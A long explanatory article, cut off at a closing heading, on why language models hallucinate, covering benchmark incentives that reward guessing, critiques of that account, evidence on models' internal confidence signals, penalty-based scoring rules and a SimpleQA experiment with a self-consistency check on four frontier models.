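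Kalai and colleagues contrast guessing with the habit some chatbots have of beginning too many responses with "Certainly". A developer can measure that habit with a single test and train it away, because the opening word has little effect on other scores. But a model that stops guessing loses points on nearly every major benchmark. The researchers therefore want to change the scoring of existing tests so that it penalizes honest abstentions less heavily.

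The way people report results can also defeat the purpose of separate tests. SimpleQA counts errors and abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that people often report accuracy as its main result, contrary to what its creators intended.

The argument depends on how much weight people give to each test. If the hallucination test counted for half of the total score, Model A would lead by 15 points. A company could also set a maximum hallucination rate that every release must meet, however accurate the model is. One more benchmark would be enough if developers used it in either of these ways.

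Changing the main tests faces a similar obstacle. The organisers of influential leaderboards have so far shown little interest in hallucination tests, and they would have to adopt the new scoring. Kalai and colleagues call the problem "socio-technical" in the preprint because of this need for adoption. If adopted, their proposal would have the advantage of removing the penalty for admitting uncertainty from the tests that developers already care about.

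### Doubts about the audit

The audit describes the leaderboards as they stood in June 2025, ten months before the Nature paper appeared. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating that year, and Stanford CRFM put HELM into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Eight of the audit's ten benchmarks came from one or both of these leaderboards. Developers may still use the benchmarks, but the audit can't show which tests have the most influence now.

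Old benchmarks also reward guessing less as models improve. Phan and colleagues reported in January 2025 that leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU. Such a model has at most 10% of the questions left to guess on, so a version that admitted uncertainty instead of guessing would lose few points. The incentive to guess is greater on difficult tests, where models are often unsure.

Ten benchmarks are also a small sample of the hundreds in use, and Kalai and Zhang did not pick them at random. They had reason to focus on prominent leaderboards, since obscure tests have little influence on developers. But they left out Chatbot Arena, a well-known leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Its rankings do not depend on accuracy, so Observation 1 does not apply to them directly. Voters might prefer a confident guess to an honest abstention, or they might punish answers they recognise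 as false. The ten benchmarks also include few direct tests of factual recall, where models invent birthdays and dissertation titles.

The audit's most serious gap is that it covers only public benchmarks. Developers also use private tests and user feedback, and they may give these more weight than any public leaderboard. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. A private test that followed this order would discourage at least some guessing. The audit therefore establishes that public scores reward guessing, but not how strongly developers' incentives as a whole reward it.

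## Whether models can tell when they do not know

A penalty for wrong answers can reduce guessing only if a model has an internal signal that separates the questions it will get right from the ones it will get wrong, and only if that signal can affect whether it answers. Observation 1 assumes this by giving the test-taker beliefs about the right answer. Two critics of the study deny that language models have anything like these beliefs.

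### The objection that a model can only generate

In December 2025, Ackermann and Emanuilov published *Incentives or Ontology?* as a direct reply to the preprint. They argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and that no reward can remove it.

Ackermann and Emanuilov start from the fact that a transformer is designed to always produce a next token. Calling an answer a guess implies that the model could have withheld it, and they say that it could not.

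They also deny that a model's probabilities measure knowledge. They argue that a low probability shows only that similar text was rare in the training data. When the data contain little about a subject, such as an obscure scholar, the model has weak evidence about what comes next and nothing to indicate that information is missing, so it produces something plausible. They accept that training can make a model produce "I don't know", but they regard this as another learned phrase, which appears when a prompt resembles the prompts that preceded it in training. They consider it a category error to treat the phrase as a sign of doubt.

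A transformer always produces tokens, but it can still abstain, because a grader can count "I don't know" as an abstention. The incentive account of hallucination doesn't require models to have beliefs either. It requires only an internal quantity that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and training that teaches the model to say "I don't know" when that quantity is low. The account would be wrong if models could not distinguish information they have from information they lack, which researchers can test.

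### The Licensing Oracle experiment

For evidence, the two critics rely on an experiment from a month earlier, which Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) describe in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*. They generated 17,726 questions about US rivers from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They also used DBpedia to build a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links, such as which river flows into which. Their Licensing Oracle, a program outside the model, checks each claim against the graph and substitutes an abstention if the graph does not support it.

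The researchers compared the Oracle with training a model to abstain. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on data in which "I don't know" replaced incorrect answers. Only 56.7% of the resulting model's abstentions were appropriate, and it abstained in 63.7% of the cases where it should have. With the Oracle, every abstention was appropriate and no unsupported answer got through. The Oracle had the same results on 595 questions about which philosophers influenced one another.

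The Oracle's perfect score largely follows from the definitions. Ackermann and Emanuilov count an abstention as appropriate if the graph does not support the claim, which is also the Oracle's main test for abstaining. The Oracle resembles the database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues used to show that hallucination is avoidable. It also relied on a language model for about 15% of the graph's attributes, and the evaluation assumed that the system would extract every claim correctly.

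The experiment also doesn't test incentives, because it didn't vary any reward or penalty. It shows that one training run on one small model, which got under 9% of the questions right, produced poor abstentions. A model that abstained at random would score whatever share of the questions called for abstention. That share need not be half, so 56.7% may not be close to chance, although Ackermann and Emanuilov say it is.

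### Confidence before and after reinforcement learning

Multiple-choice tests make a model's calibration easy to check because the model gives a probability to each of the letters A to D. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts from such tests showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports a similar check on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with only 55% of the older GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability.

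Post-training is when a model has to learn to abstain, and in the charts it appears to damage the confidence signal. This doesn't prove the critics right, because a badly calibrated signal can still be useful. Suppose a model gives 99% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and 95% to answers that are right half the time. Both figures are too high, but a rule to abstain below 97% would still work well.

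Such a rule depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. GPT-4o, a post-trained model, scored 0.85 on 5,000 trivia questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), so post-training had not destroyed the signal.

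The damage to calibration also depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version that was fine-tuned and then put through direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferences between pairs of answers. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, because fine-tuning on examples uses a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, as pretraining does, while preference training does not.

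### Agreement between repeated answers

Free-form answers have no multiple-choice letters to compare, and researchers often can't see a commercial model's probabilities. They can instead ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday are a small example of disagreement. Kalai and colleagues also check for agreement between repeated answers in their own experiment.

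OpenAI's paper on SimpleQA, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), compares how often a model gives its most common answer with how often that answer is right. On this measure, o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, accuracy rose with stated confidence, but the two were far from equal.

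### Features that respond to familiar names

Some researchers have looked inside models for signs of whether they know something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested two Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features active for only one class.

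Ferrando and colleagues found features that distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name. A known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", and an unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". When they strengthened the unknown-name feature in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also declined a question about a well-known player. In one example, strengthening the known-name feature made the model invent facts about a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

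The features came from the base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training can connect an existing signal to the answer "I don't know" without having to create the signal. Something like this must be true for the incentive account to hold.

In 2025, researchers traced more of the mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that promote a "can't answer" response appear to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model did not recognise the name, so it apologised and declined to answer. When they artificially activated the features for known answers, it named a sport, seemingly at random. Declining is therefore the default in this model, which is almost the reverse of what Ackermann and Emanuilov describe.

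The same mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-name features were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The signal seems to have depended on whether the name was familiar rather than whether the model could recall a paper by that person.

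This is probably only part of the mechanism. The researchers had to change the features by far more than they normally vary, and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in a small Gemma chat model that predicted wrong answers before the model answered, with an AUROC of 0.73.

### How well models use their confidence

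*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence controls when it abstains. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, turned SimpleQA into a multiple-choice test with four options. They first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 questions with no way to abstain and recorded the probability of each chosen option. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers applied a correction that moderates them but keeps their order. On a separate set of questions, the corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90.

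The researchers then asked GPT-4o the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain. It abstained 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence affects abstention by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest shift towards low confidence and on 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that a transformer cannot use uncertainty to guide abstention.

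However, GPT-4o used its confidence badly. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer, and when it could abstain, 69.1% of the answers it gave were right. The comparison with random abstention is unflattering:

| Per 100 questions | Errors avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the option to abstain | 23 | 34 |
| Abstaining on the same number at random | 21 | 36 |

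A signal with an AUROC of 0.90 should allow much better choices than this. The prompt may partly explain the result, because it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although they all had one. Even so, the result suggests that GPT-4o's weakness lay less in the signal than in how it used the signal to decide whether to answer, which better incentives might improve.

Gemma 3 27B's confidence was less useful for telling its correct answers from its errors, with an AUROC of only 0.62 on this test. A direct reading of its internal activity did no better, at 0.59. A model like this would have to withhold many correct answers to avoid its errors, however well its developer trained it to abstain.

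Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even if the instructions required only about 46% confidence. Gemma rarely abstained under the same instructions, and the researchers had to reword them before it responded properly.

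### Errors made with high certainty

All of this helps only when the model has low confidence in its wrong answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) shows that models can hallucinate with high internal certainty, even when they know the correct answer. Existing methods for reducing hallucination had little effect on these errors.

*HACK* (2025) found that models had high certainty in 9% to 43% of the hallucinations they produced despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. These percentages exclude hallucinations about facts the models never learned. The experiments also found many correct answers with low certainty, which a strict rule for abstaining would discard.

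In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) question much of the earlier research on detecting hallucinations. They take a question that a model got wrong and ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from an effect in people, who readily say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark although they know it was Noah. If the model is always wrong and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If it is always wrong but sometimes expresses doubt, they do not count the error as a hallucination.

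Kim and colleagues used these categories to re-evaluate 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucination on two models. The detection methods flagged answers that expressed doubt more often than they flagged either type of hallucination. Good results in earlier studies may therefore come largely from detecting answers in which the doubt was already visible to the reader. Confabulations were the hardest type to correct and were also hard to detect.

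When a model's wrong answer sounds certain, its internal signals may still indicate uncertainty. Kim and colleagues call an answer "confident" whenever it does not express doubt. They found that signals from inside the model were more informative about confabulations than signals from its output, so training might still teach a model to abstain in some cases where it would otherwise confabulate.

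Other evidence suggests that the confidence models state can differ from what they encode. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes", although Ferrando and colleagues had found a feature in the model that marks such names as unknown. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) describes stated confidence as often too high. Even so, in all four models that Kumaran and colleagues analysed, stated confidence helped to predict abstention after they allowed for the confidence in the models' probabilities, although it was a poorer guide than those probabilities to which answers were right.

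More recent models have this problem too. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano on rating texts for qualities such as humour. On two of the datasets, the models' stated confidence differed from their accuracy by 27 to 62 percentage points on average. Adjusting the confidence figures with 1,000 labelled examples reduced the gap to about 3 points or less. These were not factual questions, so the gap on a test such as SimpleQA could be quite different.

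It is hard to say how often the newest models are wrong but internally certain. Most of the detailed measurements come from open models or GPT-4o, because outsiders often can't see the probabilities that commercial models assign to their outputs. Published hallucination rates also often mix confident errors with hesitant ones, since only 35% of the hallucination papers that Kim and colleagues audited define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

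### Which hallucinations abstention could remove

Invented facts about obscure people and things are the best candidates for detection. An unfamiliar name activates the features that promote a refusal, and the model's answers tend to disagree when the question is repeated. The singleton-rate bound concerns the same kind of fact, which follows no pattern. Errors about such facts are the hardest to avoid in pretraining, but they may be among the easiest to catch afterwards.

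Models have more trouble telling when they don't know an obscure fact about a familiar subject, as the Karpathy example shows. A model would have to rely on its confidence in the particular answer rather than on whether it recognises the name. The GPT-4o results suggest that this confidence can be quite informative, though the Gemma results suggest that it sometimes isn't.

Abstention would also prevent semantic illusions when the model's confidence is low, but it would forgo correct answers that the model can produce. Rewording the prompt may be enough to get them.

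Abstention can do little about errors that a model is as confident in as it is in facts. Such errors could come from falsehoods that appear often in the training text. They also come from limited memory, since Guo and Li proved that the best use of it gives some falsehoods the same high confidence as facts. Asking a question repeatedly may not expose these errors either. The small models that gave the same answer to nearly every letter-counting question were consistent but usually wrong.

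A heavier penalty would not make a model abstain instead of making these errors unless it was heavy enough to make the model withhold its correct answers too. Ackermann and Emanuilov have a good case for their remedy here, because something outside the model has to check the answer, and it has to contain the fact in question.

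## Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty for wrong answers can change what a model does during a test only if the model is told about it. Researchers who penalise errors have usually applied the penalty when scoring the answers, without stating it in the question. Kalai and colleagues call a question that leaves out its scoring rules a closed rubric. They propose open rubrics, which put the rules in the question.

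A short instruction can state the scoring rules. United Nations University's *Why AI keeps making up facts* uses the preprint's template with a 75% threshold: "Answer only if you are >75% confident, since mistakes are penalized 3 points". The instruction also gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know". An open rubric can also leave errors unpenalized. One example in the Nature paper, "only fully correct answers receive credit (so make your best guess if unsure)", states the rule that ordinary accuracy scoring uses.

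### Two forms of the same rule

In the error-penalty form, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering scores more on average than abstaining, which scores zero, when the model's chance of being right, p, is greater than L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. This threshold, t, is 0.75 when L = 3. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. A model that is 70% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average.

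The other form rewards abstention. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right earns p on average, so a model should answer if p is above t. For example, if abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues mostly use this form because the incentive is easier to see.

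To get from the second form to the first, we subtract t from every score and divide by 1 − t:

- Correct answer: (1 − t)/(1 − t) = 1
- Abstention: (t − t)/(1 − t) = 0
- Wrong answer: (0 − t)/(1 − t) = −L

Kalai and colleagues use four thresholds:

| Threshold (t) | Error penalty (L) | Expected score for answering when 80% sure | Expected score for answering when 70% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
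| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The preprint misprints the penalty for a confidence threshold of 0.75 as 2, although its own formula, t/(1 − t), gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The Nature version has the correct figure.

At any one threshold, both forms rank models in the same order. Averaging over several thresholds can produce different rankings, because the error-penalty form divides by 1 − t, which enlarges the differences between models at higher thresholds. A leaderboard that averaged penalty scores over all four thresholds would give the strictest, t = 0.9, ten times the weight of ordinary accuracy (t = 0).

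The tester has to set the threshold. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes a penalty that depends on a confidence level the model outputs. Taken literally, that version would fail, because a model could always avoid the penalty by reporting zero confidence.

### Why a hidden penalty forces a trade-off

*Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to the study's code, explains that the researchers need to ask a closed-rubric question only once. The model's answer can't depend on a penalty that isn't stated in the question, so they rescore the same answer at each penalty. This also means that the model has to use one level of caution for every penalty.

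Suppose three models are each 60% sure of their answers to 100 questions, and that their confidence is accurate. The first always answers, the second always abstains, and the third reads the penalty and uses it to decide whether to answer.

| Error penalty (L) | Always answers | Always abstains | Follows the stated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −60 | 0 | 0 |
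| 9 | −300 | 0 | 0 |

With a closed rubric, a model can use only the first two strategies, or a mixture of them, on these questions. Answering is better at the two lower penalties and abstaining is better at the two higher ones, so the better strategy depends on a penalty that the models were not given. Only a model that is always correct avoids this trade-off. With an open rubric, a single model can match the better strategy at every penalty.

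SimpleQA separates errors from abstentions, but its questions don't say how confident a model should be before answering. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced the benchmark, says that an ideal model would not attempt questions when it is not confident of the answer. Without a stated threshold, two developers could both aim for this ideal and build models that behave quite differently.

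Kalai and colleagues say in the preprint that a single model "may be best" across all explicit thresholds. Stating the threshold removes the built-in conflict between the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that one model will score best at every threshold. A model that knows a lot but judges its own confidence badly could lead at t = 0 and fall behind at t = 0.9.

#### Behavioural calibration

The preprint calls this ability to adjust behavioural calibration. A behaviourally calibrated model gives the most useful response in which it is at least t confident, and abstains if it has no such response. The preprint's formal definition mistakenly has the model abstain when its probability of being correct is *greater* than the target. Vempala gave the intended version in a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, explaining that the model should say "I don't know" when its confidence is below the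 target, and that the target can change with the context.

Testers can check whether a model is behaviourally calibrated without asking it for probabilities, by comparing its correct answers and errors at different thresholds. Suppose a model answers 500 questions at t = 0.75 but declines to answer 100 of them at t = 0.9. If it is behaviourally calibrated, its confidence in those 100 answers was between 75% and 90%, so roughly 75 to 90 of them should have been right. If only 40 were right, the model was overconfident at the lower threshold, and if 98 were right, it was too cautious at the higher one.

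This method also avoids a problem with measuring confidence from a model's probabilities. A model can phrase the same correct answer in a huge number of ways, so it may assign a tiny probability to any one wording even when its confidence in the fact is high. Behavioural calibration depends only on whether the model answered and whether it was right.

### Chow's rule, exams and earlier prompts

The arithmetic is much older than language models, and Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's plain-language account that the idea is not new. They cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a machine that recognises patterns, such as printed characters, should reject an uncertain case instead of classifying it. If the penalty is 1 for an error and d for a rejection, the machine should classify a case only when its best guess has a probability above 1 − d of being correct. An abstention that earns t points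 falls 1 − t short of a correct answer, so d is 1 − t and Chow's rule gives the threshold t.

Exams are a closer precedent, because students know the rule and can act on it. The preprint lists the Indian entrance exams JEE, NEET and GATE, the AMC contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. The old SAT took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options, which makes t = 0.2. The AMC 12 instead gives partial credit for a blank, with 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer, which makes t = 0.25.

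These rules are mild compared with the study's thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. On the old SAT, a blind guess neither gained nor lost points on average, and a student who could rule out even one option did better to guess. With a threshold of 0.9, answering raises the expected score only when the test-taker is more than 90% confident.

Some language-model researchers had also penalised errors before, though mostly without telling the model. The preprint cites one exception, a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, which used "risk-informing" prompts that state the penalty. The first of the two changes that Kalai and colleagues propose, stating the penalty in the question, therefore has at least one precedent.

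They also propose adding the rule to tests that developers already care about. Most earlier work put error penalties into specialised hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want open-rubric versions of mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and Kalai also mentioned GPQA and the mathematics competition AIME in his MIT lecture. On SWE-bench, for instance, a working repair could earn 1 point, "I can't find the bug" could earn 0 and a faulty repair could lose 3. The questions and the answer key would stay the same. Organisers could keep their existing accuracy score by including a version with t = 0 that invites the model to guess.

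On a multiple-choice test with four options, any penalty below a third of a point still makes guessing worthwhile for a model that knows nothing. Larger penalties would also discourage guessing when graders are lenient. With a 3-point penalty, a model guessing a birthday it doesn't know would lose about 2.8 points on average, even if the grader accepted 5% of wrong answers.

### Stakes that vary and that users don't state

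No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues contrast the stakes of inventing an acronym's expansion with those of misstating how much an elevator can carry. The stakes can also differ for the same question. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a birthday, which may hardly matter in casual conversation but could matter a great deal in a hospital that uses it to check a patient's treatment. A fixed penalty of 1, as in the "net score" that Anthropic has used, encourages a model to answer in all of these cases whenever it is more than 50% sure.

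Kalai and colleagues reply that the threshold stated in a test doesn't have to match the actual harm of an error. It can be arbitrary or even random, because the test measures whether the model adjusts to it. Developers who can't agree on the correct penalty for a wrong birthday can still agree on whether a model followed the stated rule. However, such a test doesn't measure whether a model can tell that a wrong elevator capacity matters more than a wrong acronym. Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics with suitable scores for each context could measure that skill, but they note that assessing different harms is hard.

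A more serious limit is that users rarely state a threshold. Closed rubrics resemble ordinary use more closely, as the Nature paper acknowledges. A model could learn to follow stated penalties perfectly and still make up an answer when someone asks what PGGB stands for without stating a penalty.

The paper answers that people make this distinction easily. Students guess in exams because they know they are being tested, and they guess less in everyday life. Accuracy tests with closed rubrics don't give models this cue, so models end up permanently "in exam mode". If tests that reward guessing state this in their questions, a developer can train a model to abstain by default without losing points on those tests. This removes one obstacle to making models more cautious. But open rubrics don't test what a model does when nobody mentions the stakes, so someone still has to choose a default and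 check it with ordinary questions.

OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, partly settle the default by ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because any penalty above zero satisfies it. A penalty of 0.01 makes it worth answering above about 1% confidence, while a penalty of 9 makes it worth answering only above 90%.

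The model can't easily fill in the missing number itself. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what the user will do with the answer. The same post describes defaults that developers and users can override with explicit instructions, which suggests a practical use for stated thresholds outside tests. The preprint allows the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. A company that builds a service for hospitals could set a high threshold there, so its users wouldn't need to think about it.

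### Hedged answers and long answers

The scoring rule sorts every response into one of three categories: correct answers, errors and abstentions. People can also express doubt by saying "I would guess", asking a question in return or being deliberately vague. If a model can give the season of Kalai's birthday with enough confidence, but not the day, "sometime in autumn" may well be its most useful response. Counting that as an abstention gives the model no credit for getting the season right, while counting it as fully correct rewards vague answers even when the model could give the exact date.

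Kalai and colleagues accept this criticism and call their own scheme a "false trichotomy". They argue that three categories are still better than two, because the third lets a model say "I don't know". They also doubt that models should always state exact probabilities, because doing so can produce sentences like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects that penalties, like accuracy, score a single response without accounting for how the model spread its probability over the others. Two models might both give the same wrong date with a probability of 40%, but one puts most of its remaining probability on "I don't know" and the other puts it on more wrong dates. Both would lose the same number of points for that response, although the first was much closer to abstaining. Burns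 proposes the Distributional Correctness Score to capture this difference.

The distinction is real and could help a developer decide which model will be easier to make more cautious. It matters less to a user, who normally sees one response. It is also harder to measure in commercial models. Repeated sampling would show some of it, because the first model would say "I don't know" more often than the second. A test with several stated thresholds might also show some of it, if the first model started abstaining at a lower threshold.

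Long answers cause a different problem, because a model can be above the threshold on every claim but below it on the whole answer. Suppose a biography would contain 20 independent claims, and the model's confidence in each is 95%. If one false claim makes the whole answer an error, the chance that the biography is correct is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At a threshold of 0.75, the model should decline to write it. With five claims, the chance rises to 77% and the model should answer.

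That may be a reasonable incentive up to a point, since leaving out doubtful details is one way to avoid hallucination. But a rule that awards 1 point to any correct biography, however short, gives no credit for the other 15 claims. Kalai and colleagues say it would be natural to measure degrees of hallucination for answers like this by the number of errors. For example, a tester could apply the penalty to each claim separately, so that the model gains a little for every detail above the confidence threshold. The tester would then have to divide the text into claims and decide how much each one is worth.

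## The experiment on four models

SimpleQA avoids the problem of scoring long answers because each of its 4,326 questions has one short answer. Kalai and colleagues used it to test which kind of scoring would give a developer a reason to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They applied one such method to four models and compared each model's scores with and without it, first under closed rubrics and then under open ones.

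### How SimpleQA works

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* explains that a human trainer wrote each question and its reference answer, and linked to a web page that supported the answer. A second trainer answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change over time. For example, a trainer could ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. About a third of the answers are dates.

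The questions also had to be difficult. Trainers looked at four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and used a question only if at least one response was wrong. Models therefore probably make far more errors on SimpleQA than on the factual questions people usually ask. The best of the eight models in the original tests, o1-preview, answered 42.7% correctly.

A language model grades the responses. It marks a response as correct if the response contains the full reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. A response that contradicts the reference answer is incorrect even if it hedges, for instance by saying "I'm not sure" alongside a wrong name. Any other response counts as not attempted. OpenAI's researchers read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. They also estimated that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for instance because the wording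 is ambiguous or reputable sources disagree.

The same researchers suggested subtracting points for wrong answers, and noted that none of their eight models would score above zero with a penalty of 9. They did not propose telling the models about the penalty.

### The consistency check

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the questions to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and kept its default settings. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

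The method for reducing hallucination relies on the tendency of made-up answers to vary. It has three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees the question with both answers and judges whether they are consistent.
3. If they are, the system gives the first answer. If not, it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues chose this check because it is simple, and say that some other methods work better or cost less.

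For the closed rubric, the prompt contained only the question. For the open rubric, the researchers added a line stating the reward for abstaining, at thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9). A small trial that worded the rule as an error penalty suggested similar results.

At a threshold of 0, the added line is an instruction never to abstain. This rules out the third step, so the model instead picks the better of its two answers.

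The scores without the check are averages over the same two answers that the check used. This removes much of the luck from the comparison, since an unusually good pair raises both scores.

### Fewer errors, lower accuracy

The table gives the mean score per question, in the error-penalty form.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
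| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| with the check | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| with the check | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| with the check | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| with the check | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.17 |

All sixteen differences between a model with the check and the same model without it are statistically significant. If the check had no effect, differences this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 trials.

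The closed-rubric columns also reveal the error rates. Both columns score the same answers, and a penalty of 1 takes one point off for each error, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5 this is 0.49 − 0.05 = 0.44 without the check and 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14 with it. The same subtraction for every model gives these approximate figures:

| Per 100 questions, closed rubric | Errors without the check | Errors with the check | Correct answers lost | Abstentions with the check |
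|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28 | 9 | 10 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 47 | 15 | 13 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 46 |

The check was fairly good at choosing which answers to withhold. With it, GPT-5 abstained on about 37 more questions in every 100, and only 7 of the withheld answers were correct. Withholding the same number at random would have lost about 20 correct answers.

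Accuracy still fell for all four models, as it was bound to, because the check can only replace an answer with an abstention. The experiment adds a measure of how much a developer would lose by using the check. If xAI alone had adopted it, Grok 4 would have fallen from a tie for second place to last, just behind Claude Opus 4.5, even though it would have made a third as many errors as before.

A penalty of 1 point per error reverses this result even with a closed rubric. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favorable trade-off, avoiding 19 errors but losing 10 correct answers. With a penalty of a little over half a point, the check still raises its score, and the other three models need a smaller penalty. An ordinary error penalty would therefore give developers a reason to adopt the check, whether or not the penalty is stated in the questions.

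### Errors that survive the check

The check missed about a third of the errors made by Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, compared with two thirds of those made by Claude Opus 4.5. It misses an error if the model gives the same wrong answer twice, or if the model labels two conflicting answers as consistent.

Repeated errors are a known weakness of this kind of method. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 additional samples. They tested open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more.

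A method that measures agreement among a model's answers cannot distinguish repeated errors from knowledge. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, one such method had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied and 0.46 for repeated errors, slightly worse than chance. But different models seldom shared these errors. The larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding information from a second model's internal activity. Checking answers with a different company's model might likewise catch some of the errors that remained in the four-model experiment, where each model judged its own answers.

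### What the open rubric changed

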